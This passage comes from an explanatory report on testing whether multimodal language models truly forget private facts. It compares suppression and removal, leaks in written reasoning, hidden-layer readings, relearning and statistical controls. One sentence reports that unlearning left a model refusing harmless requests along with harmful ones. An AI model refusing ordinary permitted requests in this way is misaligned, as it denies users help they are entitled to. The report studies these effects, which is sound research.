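| Qwen with CAGUL | 37.1 | 23.8 | 3.1 |

On Llama, all three scores are below the reference's, so the tests would pass a model whose weights still hold every record. The keyword scores are suspiciously low, as they were for refusal training on the same benchmark, but the membership score, which exposed refusal training, showed no problem here. On Qwen, the tests found the remaining facts only because the filter worked poorly.

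All these questions came with a picture. A text-only question bypasses both added networks, so the model must answer it exactly as it did before they were added. This would reveal the private records only if the model could already retrieve them by name. It learned them from questions with photos, and Wen and colleagues' model, which learned favourite numbers that way, rarely retrieved them by name. A tester therefore needs the model's score on text-only questions from before the filter was added.

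Testing with new photos would also be useful. FIUBench has one photo per person, so the detector only had to pick out pictures it had seen in training. If the detector fails to recognise a new photo of Dorte, the original model answers as usual.

### Facts that stay in the written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, a private fact can appear in the reasoning even if the final answer leaves it out. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, look for such leaks in two ways. A program searches the reasoning for the exact fact, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether any step implies it, as "He lives in Tokyo" implies that he lives in Japan. The leak score is the average of the two detection rates, so a leak that only one method catches counts as half.

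In *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, from November 2026, GPT-5.4 marks the steps in a reference chain of reasoning that contain private information. A program extracts names, places, years and other details from those steps, discards any that the question or permitted evidence already gives, and searches the tested model's reasoning for the rest. GPT-5.4-mini judges the cases that the program can't settle and is told not to count a wrong name as a leak. The whole example counts as a leak if either check finds at least one recovered step.

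These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on invented people. Answer overlap is ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other two columns are percentages of forget-set examples.

| Method | Answer overlap, forget set | Private fact in reasoning | Invented claim in reasoning | Answer overlap, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 98.9 | 22.5 | 68.9 |
| Gradient difference | 70.8 | 66.6 | 56.1 | 65.0 |
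| Negative preference optimisation | 54.5 | 86.9 | 38.4 | 51.4 |
| R²MU | 17.4 | 54.2 | 36.8 | 19.4 |
| R-MUSE | 71.8 | 96.2 | 24.7 | 67.1 |
| VKCR | 31.3 | 35.3 | 21.3 | 59.4 |

After unlearning with R²MU, which disrupts the activations behind the reasoning, the model's final answers overlapped little with the recorded answers, but its reasoning still contained private facts in 54.2% of the examples. The study does not report how often both happened in the same reply. The low overlap is also not good evidence of withholding, because overlap fell just as far for people the model should have remembered.

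*LEMUR* (Zhong, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer contrast for R1-Onevision-7B, a model trained to reason. Huo and colleagues' method, MMUnlearner, lowered the model's fill-in accuracy on people to forget from 16.0% to 5.5%, while accuracy on the other people changed little. But the model's reasoning still revealed private details 58.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% before unlearning. This measure counts any private detail about the person, including details the question didn't ask for. The leak rates may also be unusually high because the teacher model that wrote the training examples had access to the person's other details when it wrote the reasoning.

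Zhong and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL, which was not trained to reason by reinforcement learning, leaked 62.2% of the time before unlearning. Their figures therefore don't support their argument that models with this training leak much more than ordinary ones.

A model can also mention a recorded fact by luck or habit. The November study tested for this by replacing the photo, using a second set of invented people. Before unlearning, the reasoning contained private facts for 50.3% of the examples with the right photo, 22.5% with a different photo and 15.5% with a blank image. The study's own method, VKCR, trains the model to continue with a harmless description where the private fact would have come. After VKCR, the rates were 7.4%, 19.0% and 13.2%, so the model leaked less with the right photo than with a blank image. That suggests it still responds to the person's photo and has learned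 to withhold the facts, although the study's aim was only to stop the photo from giving access to them.

### Blocking words as the model writes

R-MUSE and LEMUR are meant to stop leaks in the reasoning without changing any weights. Li and colleagues' R-MUSE shifts the model's activations toward those that accompany a refusal. In their tests on LLaVA, it lowered leakage from 78.5% to 38.5%. The November study found almost no effect, using a rebuilt version of the method because no code was public.

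LEMUR, Zhong and colleagues' method, works from a list $\Phi$ of forbidden words or word pieces for each person. At each step the model assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every possible next piece $v$. LEMUR adds up the probabilities of the forbidden ones,

$$P=\sum_{v\in\Phi}p(v),$$

and steps in when $P$ reaches a threshold. The threshold is lower when the model is undecided between many continuations, because the researchers found that such hesitation often comes just before a private detail. LEMUR then removes the forbidden pieces and steers the next steps toward the picture and phrases such as "I'm not sure".

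On R1-Onevision, LEMUR reduced leakage in the reasoning from 61.6% to 11.3%, while blocking the forbidden words alone left it at 42.0%. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 59.2% to 26.0%, close to chance, and fill-in accuracy fell to 1.0%. Every fact is still in the weights and would be available again if someone switched LEMUR off, although Zhong and colleagues describe the result as genuine forgetting.

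### Refusals, inventions and gibberish

Most tests of forgetting only check whether the right answer is missing, and ignore what the model says instead. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025), in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models*, a study published at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, compared the replies that different methods produce. They made two LLaVA models forget celebrities, then showed each model a photo and asked for specific information about the person. These are the replies they print for a photo of Rihanna, with what a user might reasonably conclude:

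| Method | Reply | What a user might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The word "known", over and over | The model is broken |
| Negative preference optimisation | Nothing | The request failed |
| Training on random answers | A short biography of Donald Trump | The photo shows Trump |
| Refusal training | "I'm not the best source for that information." | The model may know but won't tell |
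| PUBG | A description of her hair and make-up | The model doesn't recognise her |

With ten celebrities to forget, all five methods had a perfect success rate, on new photos as well as those used in training. The measure compares the words of a reply with the person's Wikipedia summary and with summaries of other people. A reply passes if any of the other summaries matches it at least as well as the person's own. An empty reply passes because it matches none of the summaries, so they all tie.

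Kim and colleagues also prompted the original models to forget what they knew and describe only what they could see, which amounts to a control. Both models again had a perfect success rate, even though all their knowledge was intact, so the measure doesn't distinguish removing knowledge from obeying an instruction. The researchers ran this test for a different purpose, to check the replies that PUBG, their own method, trains a model to imitate.

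Instructions to forget worked much better here than in VLM-UnBench. The models and wording differ, but the question format probably matters too. In Chew and colleagues' tests, refusal training likewise changed Qwen's free-form answers far more than its multiple-choice answers.

An invented answer can be worse for the person concerned than a leak, for example if a model trained to forget Dorte's real record makes up a criminal conviction for her. Inventions can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. In the November study, gradient difference cut the share of examples with a private fact in the reasoning by about a third, but more than doubled the share with an invented claim. A refusal is more honest, but if the model refuses only for certain people, it reveals whom it was trained to forget.

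### When withholding may be enough

Reliable withholding may be all a hosted service needs. Its users can reach the model only through the company's interface, and the company controls the prompt, the filters and the part of each reply that users see. If no question brings out Dorte's address, its presence in the weights doesn't help strangers find it. Withholding can also do less damage to the model than unlearning. CAGUL did not change Llama's scores on two general tests, while gradient ascent lowered both.

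But the protection has to cover every way of asking, and none of these methods has been shown to do that. A filter on pictures doesn't block questions that give Dorte's name. If users or connected programs can read the model's reasoning, filtering only the final answer doesn't help. The company also has to keep the filter working each time it updates the model.

Anyone who has the weights can leave the filter out, so withholding isn't enough if the company publishes the weights, lets customers run their own copies or has the weights stolen. The fact can also spread if the company trains a new model on the old one's unfiltered predictions, as Gu and colleagues' experiment showed.

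Withholding an answer also doesn't satisfy someone who wants the company to stop holding the information, and it may require the company to keep more of it. LEMUR needs a list of the details it is supposed to hide, and CAGUL needs a detector trained on photos of the people who asked to be forgotten.

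## Looking for the fact inside the model

If a model fails every question about Dorte Vinkel's birthplace, the fact may be gone, or the tester may have asked the wrong questions. A tester who has the weights can also read the activations between layers, restore a part that unlearning changed, or train the model a little more and see what returns. Khan and colleagues also looked inside their models, but they measured the distance between a model's activations and the reference's, which doesn't show whether a particular fact is still readable.

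Papers that attack unlearned models mostly conclude that the knowledge is easy to recover. Each test needs a control because, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* points out, some tests may give the model the information they then find in it.

### Deleting one answer at a time

Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, built UnLOK-VQA, a set of 500 questions about photos. They kept only questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B could already answer and whose answers were a single token. For each question, they made a small edit to one layer of LLaVA's language model to delete the answer, then tried to get it back.

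One photo shows a cat lying in an open suitcase. The question is "What issues would someone have bringing this suitcase on a plane?" and the answer is "cat". To test the deletion, the researchers made new versions of the picture and the question that should still have the same answer, at three distances from the original:

| Distance | Picture | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Random speckles added | An irrelevant opening phrase added |
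| Middle | One irrelevant object replaced | Paraphrased by another model |
| Far | A new picture, generated from a description of the old one | An opening that tells the model it has vast knowledge |

They also made neighbouring questions with different answers, which the model should still get right. Some ask about another part of the photo, such as whether the suitcase is open. Others pair the original question with a generated picture that calls for a different answer. Human checkers rejected about a quarter of the first group and a third of the neighbours, so the researchers filtered the whole set by hand.

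With the weights, a tester can also look for the answer in the model's hidden layers. A language model normally multiplies the activations of its last layer by an output matrix to score every possible next word piece. The logit lens, a technique from interpretability research, applies the same matrix to earlier layers:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(U h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, $U$ is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "cat" is likely halfway through the model but unlikely at the end, the edit has left the answer in place and blocked it on the way out.

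Patil and colleagues collected the likeliest word pieces from each layer, up to 20 candidates in all, and counted a success if the right answer was among them. A second reading collects the word pieces whose probability rises and falls sharply from one layer to the next. The tests with changed pictures and questions also allow 20 candidates. These are the success rates for the six deletion objectives, in percent, using the far versions of the pictures and questions:

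| Objective | What the edit trains the model to do | Hidden layers | New picture | New question | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | Say "I don't know" or a dummy word | 77.7 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| Error injection | Give a false answer | 42.3 | 36.6 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer improbable | 30.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Maximum entropy | Be as uncertain as possible, in chosen layers too | 18.5 | 30.4 | 40.2 | 43.1 |
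| Fact erasure with rewordings | As fact erasure, on reworded questions too | 15.9 | 20.3 | 23.7 | 32.2 |
| Head projection | Keep the answer out of the top candidates, in chosen layers too | 3.6 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 15.7 |

Fact erasure cut the probability of the right answer to the original question by 95.6%, which is nearly a success by the usual measure. But a new picture still brought back 32% of the answers, a new question 39%, and the two together 45.5%. Patil and colleagues call the first two image-only and text-only attacks, but every question came with a picture, so the 39% doesn't measure how well asking by name works. It is also uncertain whether combining the attacks helps, because another of their tables gives 46.3% for new questions alone against the same edit.

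Training the model to give an empty response removed the least, and the second hidden-layer reading still recovered 93.0% of the answers. Head projection was the best defence. The first reading recovered only 3.6% of the answers after this edit, but that figure understates how much remained, because the edit trains the model to keep the answer out of the kind of list that the first reading collects. The second reading, which the edit did not target directly, recovered 13.3%.

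### What a success in twenty guesses means

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) had already used hidden-layer readings on text-only models and recovered up to 38% of deleted facts. They give three reasons for allowing an attacker several guesses. The attacker may be able to check each guess, as with a password. The attacker may not need to know which guess is right, as when harassing someone through every likely email address. Finally, a person who asked a company to delete an address is unlikely to be satisfied if the model still lists it among 20 guesses.

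Finding the right answer in a list of guesses is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. If $n$ answers are equally likely, a list of $B$ different guesses contains the right one by chance with probability $B/n$. There are eight common blood types, so a list of 20 guesses can include them all. For a birth year between 1975 and 2005, the probability is 20/31, or 65%. For an eight-digit phone number, it is one in five million, so finding the correct number on the list would be strong evidence that the model still contains it.

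The answers in UnLOK-VQA are much easier to guess than a phone number, and a model may not need to guess at all. In both examples that Patil and colleagues print, the answer is visible in the photo. One answer is "cat", and the other is "forest", to a question about the type of habitat. The far pictures may make this worse, because the image generator's instructions included the original answer. But a model can't get "Odense" from looking at Dorte's face, so the 45.5% is a poor estimate of how many private facts would survive.

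The comparison between objectives is more useful, since all six were tested on the same pictures and questions. Head projection's lower rates don't seem to come from general damage, as it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on neighbouring pictures and 2.7 on neighbouring questions. But LLaVA learned these facts in pre-training, so there is no reference model without them for measuring how often 20 guesses would succeed anyway. An easy substitute would be to check each list against the answers to other questions of the same type. If the lists for a photo of a forest contain "desert" nearly as often as "forest", the successes are little evidence that the model still holds the fact.

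### Postcodes in the output probabilities

A tester who uses invented people can apply the same reading to a model that was never trained on the fact. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this with text-only models in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, postcode and nine-digit insurance number, and trained the models until they had memorized every answer. Then they applied five unlearning methods to small groups of these facts.

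A Canadian postcode alternates letters and digits, so Hu and colleagues considered only letters or only digits at each step. Because gradient ascent pushes the correct characters toward the bottom of the ranking, they took the least likely character each time. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the model answered ordinary questions about postcodes with nonsense, but taking the least likely characters recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

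The forget set for postcodes covered only five people, with four questions about each. The score counts wrong characters, so the 97% is presumably the share of characters recovered, rather than the share of whole postcodes. That is still far above the 7% that blind guessing would get.

For refusal training, they took the most likely permitted character instead. On a scale where 1 means being wrong by 20 years or more, the average error on birth years fell from 0.82 to 0.03, or about seven months. The error on insurance numbers fell only from 0.53 to 0.33.

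Hu and colleagues then added a control that UnLOK-VQA lacks. They read a retrained reference model in the same way as the models after gradient ascent. Its scores did not change for postcodes and insurance numbers, and moved slightly in opposite directions for blood types and birth years. The reading therefore doesn't supply the answers, so the recovered postcodes must have come from the unlearned models.

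Negative preference optimisation did better. To look for weaker traces, the researchers listed the postcodes the model considered most likely and measured how close the best match was to the true one. With ten or more candidates, the best match was closer than the best among the same number of random postcodes. The reference model's most likely postcodes would have been a fairer comparison, because a model trained on hundreds of other postcodes may have learned which characters are common.

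### When the reader learns the answers

The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix, so it can't learn anyone's birthplace itself. But it can miss facts, because a middle layer may hold Odense in a form that the output matrix doesn't turn into the word "Odense". A tester could instead train a small classifier to read birthplaces from the activations, much as Gekhman and colleagues trained one to judge answers.

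Such a reader can get the fact from its own weights rather than from the model. Even the simplest reader needs about 400,000 weights to choose among 100 towns from 4,096 activations, which is enough to store the birthplaces of many people. If Dorte was in the reader's training data, it may only need to detect that the activations concern her to output her birthplace.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* measured a similar effect with text placed before a question and optimised to bring out answers. A string of 100 word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes

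$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits},$$

so the string has room for them all. To see whether this could happen, the researchers optimised a string on a copy of a small model that they had overtrained on a biology test. They then put it before the same questions to the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

A tester who trains a reader should leave Dorte out of its training data and train an identical reader on the retrained reference's activations. Only the difference between the two readers' success rates counts as evidence, because a reader that has learned to associate Danish names with Danish towns may get Odense right even without Dorte in its training data.

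### Putting the original connector back

None of these readings shows where the path from a photo to a fact has broken. The unlearning method *VL-Eraser* (2026) comes with an experiment on this question. The researchers ran gradient ascent on the invented people of MLLMU-Bench and measured what they call forget quality before training and after every pass over the data:

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{score after unlearning}}{\text{score before unlearning}}.$$

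They then repeated the measurement using questions without pictures, and separately using the same pictures but with the connector from before unlearning.

Suppose the unlearned model can no longer give Dorte's birthplace from her photo. The two tests can come out in four ways:

| Asked by name | Asked by photo, with the original connector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Odense | Odense | The fact remains, and the changed connector blocked the photo |
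| Odense | Wrong | The fact remains, but the link from the photo is broken elsewhere |
| Wrong | Odense | The fact remains, but the model no longer gives it to her name |
| Wrong | Wrong | The fact may be gone, or both routes may be blocked |

*VL-Eraser* reports that gradient ascent seemed to work on questions with pictures, but it hardly raised forget quality when questions used names instead or when the original connector was restored. Most of the apparent forgetting therefore came from a broken link between the picture and the language model. *SineProject* (2026) also traces damage from unlearning to the connector. During unlearning, the connector becomes so unstable that it barely responds to some changes in its input and greatly magnifies others, and the model starts refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones.

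Patil and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they made the head-projection edit in the connector, new pictures and questions together recovered 57.3% of the answers, compared with 15.7% when they made it in the language model. Reading the hidden layers recovered 20.5% after the connector edit and 3.6% after the language-model edit.

Forget quality exaggerates the difference between photos and names if the score is multiple-choice accuracy, because guessing alone gives about 25%. In Huo and colleagues' study, LLaVA started at 51.2% on photo questions and 38.4% on questions by name, so the highest forget quality one would expect is 0.51 for photos and 0.35 for names. The connector test avoids this problem because it uses the same photo questions before and after the swap.

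But the original connector may carry the fact back in. If the connector changed while the model was learning about Dorte, it may have learned to turn her face directly into something close to "Odense". Two controls would settle this:

- Put the same connector into the retrained reference. If the reference then answers "Odense", the connector supplied the fact.
- Give the unlearned model a connector from before it learned about Dorte. If it answers "Odense", the fact must be somewhere else in the model.

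Neither appears in the description of the experiment. Wrong answers also need a control, because the language model may have adapted to the damaged connector during unlearning and may no longer work with the old one. Questions about people the model should remember would reveal this.

### Subtracting the fact

The method itself doesn't lower the model's performance on the forget set step by step. As *VL-Eraser* describes it, it first copies the unwanted knowledge into a small set of added weights and then subtracts them from the model. Let $W$ be the weights of a feed-forward layer, $A$ the added weights, and $P$ a projection that removes the directions in which the activations for retained pictures vary. The edited layer is

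$$W' = W - AP.$$

$H_r$ denotes the activations on retained pictures, and $H_f$ denotes those on pictures to forget. The projection makes $PH_r$ nearly zero, so $W'H_r$ is almost the same as $WH_r$ and the model keeps the retained knowledge. Training makes $APH_f$ resemble $WH_f$, so the two should cancel.

The cancellation may be incomplete because the training compares the two outputs by the angle between them, which ignores their size. If $APH_f$ points in the right direction but is half as long as the original output, half of that output remains. A second loss, for predicting the recorded answers, may help correct the size but doesn't guarantee it.

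These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with photos, after unlearning 5% of the people. The first three columns of scores are for the people to forget, and the last three for those to keep.

| Method | Forget: multiple choice (%) | Forget: fill-in (%) | Forget: ROUGE-L of free answers | Keep: multiple choice (%) | Keep: fill-in (%) | Keep: ROUGE-L of free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
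| None | 51.2 | 27.1 | 0.570 | 47.9 | 26.3 | 0.494 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.4 | 21.2 | 0.392 | 39.7 | 19.2 | 0.418 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 41.9 | 17.4 | 0.510 | 42.1 | 21.8 | 0.415 |
| MMUnlearner | 32.6 | 22.4 | 0.462 | 41.9 | 24.6 | 0.458 |
| VL-Eraser | 26.2 | 13.4 | 0.256 | 43.4 | 25.8 | 0.473 |

VL-Eraser is the most selective. Its multiple-choice score on the people to forget is close to chance, and its fill-in score on the people to keep fell by only half a point. Without the projection, multiple-choice accuracy on the people to keep dropped to 36.6%. *VL-Eraser* reports an even larger advantage on questions that identify people by name, but MMUnlearner is at a disadvantage there because Huo and colleagues designed it to preserve what the model knows in text.

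It's still unclear whether VL-Eraser removes the facts. The model fills in 13.4% of the gaps about people it should have forgotten, and without a retrained reference we can't tell how many of those are guesses. The connector test doesn't help either, because the method edits only the feed-forward layers. The original connector is already in place, so putting it back changes nothing. A company that used the method would have to destroy the added weights, since they are a concentrated copy of the facts it was asked to delete.

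### Names that return after more training

Lin and colleagues looked for forgotten knowledge by giving unlearned models hints and further training. They made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the names of three celebrities and keep those of seven others, using 500 photos of each person. One of the methods, HFRU, comes from *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026). HFRU edits the vision encoder because methods that train only the language model leave the visual representation of the target in place.

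The hint for the football manager Alex Ferguson described "a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams". With such hints, the model's accuracy on the forgotten names rose from 46.0% to 79.3% after RMU, and from 4.3% to 32.7% after SLUG, which edits a single layer. The hints did not raise accuracy after HFRU or MMUnlearner. But the original model also improved with hints, from 77.3% to 89.7%, and a model could guess Ferguson from the hint alone. Giving the hint with no photo, or with a photo of another coach, would show how often models guess from the hint.

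Lin and colleagues trained the models further on either photos of the forgotten people or unrelated pictures from PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The smallest sample of photos of the forgotten people was 1% of the data, or about a dozen photos. The table gives the percentage of photos in which the models named the person correctly. Before unlearning, this was 77.3% for the three people to forget and 81.1% for the seven to keep.

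| Method | Forgotten: after unlearning | After a dozen of their photos | After 200 unrelated pictures | Kept: after unlearning | After the dozen photos | After 200 unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 4.3 | 87.0 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 82.0 | 50.3 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 78.3 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 82.7 | 69.4 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 77.7 | 71.0 | 40.6 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| UNDIAL | 0.3 | 14.7 | 27.3 | 2.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
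| HFRU | 0.3 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 98.9 |

The new training may have caused part of SLUG's jump from 4.3% to 87.0%, because the original model generated the training labels, which contained the names that unlearning was meant to remove.

After SLUG, the model named the seven people it was meant to remember in only 21.3% of their photos. The dozen photos of the other three people raised this to 82.0%, the level before unlearning. Those photos can't have taught the model the other seven people's names, so SLUG must have blocked its ability to name people in general. The three names SLUG was meant to remove were probably still in the model too.

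Lin and colleagues' detailed results show that training on 200 unrelated pictures brought back many names the model had forgotten after RMU (from 46.0% to 71.0%) and UNDIAL (from 0.3% to 27.3%). Accuracy on the people to keep also rose for all six methods in the table. These results don't support their conclusion that unrelated pictures mainly harm what the model should keep and don't bring back what it forgot. Since none of the ten celebrities belongs to the PACS categories, the recovered names are better evidence of suppression than any that returned after training on the celebrities' own photos. Patil and colleagues found something similar with fact erasure, where fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the success rate of the hidden-layer reading from 30.0% to 41.2%.

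HFRU and MMUnlearner resisted the small samples, but not the larger ones. With a quarter of the forget data, about 300 photos, the HFRU model named the forgotten people in 96.7% of their photos and the MMUnlearner model in 45.3%. Training on that many photos may have taught the models the names again. The HFRU model's accuracy on the people it was meant to remember also fell to 47.0%, perhaps because it had started giving the three forgotten names to everyone. A tester could check this by counting how often it calls a stranger Alex Ferguson.

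Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others, so that retraining wouldn't reteach the facts being tested. This method still needs a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, the researchers trained a small text-only model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors and tested it on questions about others. The model predated TOFU and had never seen any of these authors, but its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, probably because it learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

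For Dorte, the control is the retrained reference after the same further training. Celebrities have no such reference, but a tester could teach the original model the names of three strangers from a dozen photos. If it recognises them in 80% of new photos, SLUG's result could be ordinary learning. If it recognises them in only 10%, the unlearned model almost certainly still had the celebrities' names.

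## Combining the probes into one test

No single probe can distinguish removal from suppression, so a tester needs several, each with its own control. The test described here is hypothetical and its results are invented, but each step guards against a problem found in real experiments.

### Six steps for 100 birthplaces

The model should forget the birthplaces of 100 invented people, including Dorte Vinkel. It should keep everything else about them, such as their professions and hobbies, and everything about another 100 invented people. Each person has a name, several photos and an identity card.

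1. Confirm that the model has learned the birthplaces, both by photo and by name. If it can't answer by name at this stage, a later failure by name means nothing.
2. Train the reference by the same recipe, leaving out the 100 birthplaces wherever they occur. Khan and colleagues require the original model to beat the reference by at least 15 points on the forget set, which is about three standard errors with 100 questions. The two may differ by at most 3 points on the retain set.
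3. Unlearn at several strengths, because the ranking of methods can change with the learning rate, and choose between them using people who are not in the test.
4. Put the same probes to the original model, the unlearned model, the reference and a model known to be withholding the facts. Eight probes require the model to produce the town. Three use a photo (two questions and a gap to fill), three use the name in the same way, and two use masked cards. One card has the birthplace and photo covered, and the other has the birthplace and name covered. Multiple-choice questions are scored separately because they are much easier to guess.
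5. Check the retained facts, and ask plain questions about the photos, such as the colour of someone's hair.
6. Decide by a rule written down before anyone sees the results.

The combined test also needs to be validated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a procedure that includes a comparison where no difference exists, cases with a known difference, and limits, set in advance, on how large a difference can be and still count as none. For the birthplaces, two reference models trained from different random seeds should score about the same, and the original model should clearly fail.

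Such checks can expose a bad rule. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small text-only models in 45 runs and produced 820 unlearned versions. Only three versions passed the study's first set of fixed limits. The retrained reference passed in only one of the 45 runs, and the original model failed the limit for retained knowledge in 41, although it had been trained on those facts. The limits were too strict for any model to meet reliably, so the failures were weak evidence about the unlearning methods.

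### What each pattern of results allows

In the table below, a probe "works" if it recovers the fact more often than it does from the reference, and "fails" if it doesn't.

| Result | Reading it allows | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo fails, name works | Association removal | The model can no longer make out faces or pictures in general | Plain questions about the same photos, and private facts about retained people by photo |
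| Name fails, photo works | The fact remains, but the name no longer brings it out | The model could never answer by name | The score by name before unlearning |
| Free answers fail, choices work | Suppression of the reply | Unlearning damaged the model's writing, so free answers would fail for any fact | Free answers about retained people |
| Masked cards work, other probes fail | The fact is still in the weights | The mask missed some text, or the rest of the card gives the answer away | The same cards shown to the reference, and a check of the masks by hand |
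| Everything fails, including retained facts | Collapse, with no conclusion about removal | The scorer rejects the form of the replies | Reading a sample of replies, and a weaker unlearning run |
| Everything fails except hidden-layer reading | The fact survives but doesn't reach the answer | The reader learned or guessed the fact | The same reading on the reference, for people left out of the reader's training |
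| Everything fails, retained facts survive | Consistent with removal | Suppression that these probes can't detect | The model known to be withholding, and further training |

In Chew and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, the results for RMU closely matched the first row, and those for refusal training closely matched the third when the questions gave the name.

The table works best for one fact at a time, so the tester should record every answer for every person, not just the averages.

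### Allowing for guesses

Suppose the illustrative test gives these results, in percent. There are 100 questions in each row.

| Invented results | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace by photo, free answer | 91 | 7 | 6 |
| Birthplace by name, free answer | 93 | 18 | 6 |
| Birthplace by name, four options | 98 | 40 | 32 |
| Retained people by name, free answer | 94 | 90 | 93 |
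| Plain questions about the photos | 97 | 96 | 97 |

The 40% looks like the biggest leak, but much of it is guesswork. With $m$ options, the correction for blind guessing turns an accuracy $a$ into

$$\frac{a-1/m}{1-1/m},$$

so 40% with four options becomes 20%.

Even 20% is too high, because the guesses aren't blind. The reference scores 32%, presumably because a Danish name suggests a Danish town. Replacing $1/m$ with the reference's score gives $(0.40-0.32)/(1-0.32)$, or about 12%.

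### Eighteen facts against six

By name, the unlearned model produces 18 birthplaces and the reference 6. The difference is 12 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times0.82}{100}+\frac{0.06\times0.94}{100}} = 0.045.$$

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 3 to 21 points. The model has probably kept some of the birthplaces, but the test can't distinguish an excess of 3 in 100 from one of 20 in 100.

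This formula relies on an approximation that is less accurate with few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated intervals of this kind for a single model's accuracy in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For 18 against 6, an interval built from Wilson scores also runs from about 3 to 21, so the choice hardly matters here, though it matters more for counts near zero.

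Comparing the models person by person can often narrow the interval, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of comparison when two models answer the same questions. If the six people whose birthplaces the reference model gets right are all among the 18 the unlearned model gets right, the models disagree about only 12 people and the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points. If none of the six are among the 18, the models disagree about 24 people and the interval stays at about 3 to 21 points.

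The calculation also assumes that the 100 facts are independent, which is why the test uses one fact per person. If it used five facts about each of 20 people, a model that recognised a face might give all five. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error of one reading test. For the birthplaces, increasing the standard error by only half would widen the interval to between about −1 and 25, and the evidence of a leak would no longer be clear. Asking one question many times causes the same problem, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related answers when it estimates the error.

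These intervals don't account for random variation in training the reference. A second reference might produce 3 birthplaces or 10. Yang and Yeung retrained some of their references several times and used the spread between them as the smallest difference worth interpreting. Three references would be a reasonable minimum for the birthplaces.

### When nothing comes back

If the unlearned model had produced none of the 100 birthplaces, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the tester could be certain. A better bound asks how high the true recovery rate $p$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no recoveries in 100 independent trials:

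$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05, \qquad p\approx 0.03.$$

When none of $n$ patients has a side effect, medical researchers use $3/n$ as an approximate upper bound on its rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and the same question applies to a short list of probes. If a company had 10,000 deletion requests, a 3% rate would mean the model still reveals the birthplaces of 300 people. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take tests of about 3,000 facts, with none recovered.

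The bound depends heavily on which trials are independent. One of Yang and Yeung's selection rules never chose a suppression method in 45 runs. Its true rate of choosing one could still be as high as 6.4% if all 45 runs are independent, or 28.3% if only the nine underlying models are.

A score of zero can also be suspiciously low. If the reference guesses 6% of birthplaces correctly, a model that had lost them would get none of 100 right only about 0.2% of the time. A zero would suggest that the model had learned to avoid the right towns or to refuse altogether.

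A good result is more likely to be a score close to the reference model's. But if both models score 6% on 100 facts, the interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 7 points, so a tester who had decided beforehand to accept an excess of at most 5 points could not pass the unlearned model. With 400 facts and the same scores, the interval would be about −3 to 3, and the model would pass. Yang and Yeung found that of the 322 models that passed their test for remaining knowledge, only 28% were demonstrably equivalent, within the noise of retraining, to a model that had never learned the facts.

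### Counting over several probes

Someone who wants Dorte's birthplace needs only one probe to work, so it seems natural to count a fact as recovered if any of the eight brings it out. This count rises quickly through guessing alone. If each probe has an independent 6% chance of a lucky hit, the share of facts with at least one is

$$1-(1-0.06)^8 = 39\%.$$

A model that knew none of the deleted facts would still answer at least one probe correctly for 39% of them, so the tester has to count the reference model's hits over the same eight probes.

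Lucky hits are rarely independent, so the formula can't replace that count. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured it for a text-only model trained on TOFU's invented authors. They drew 200 answers to each question. If $c$ of $n$ answers contain the fact, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would contain it is

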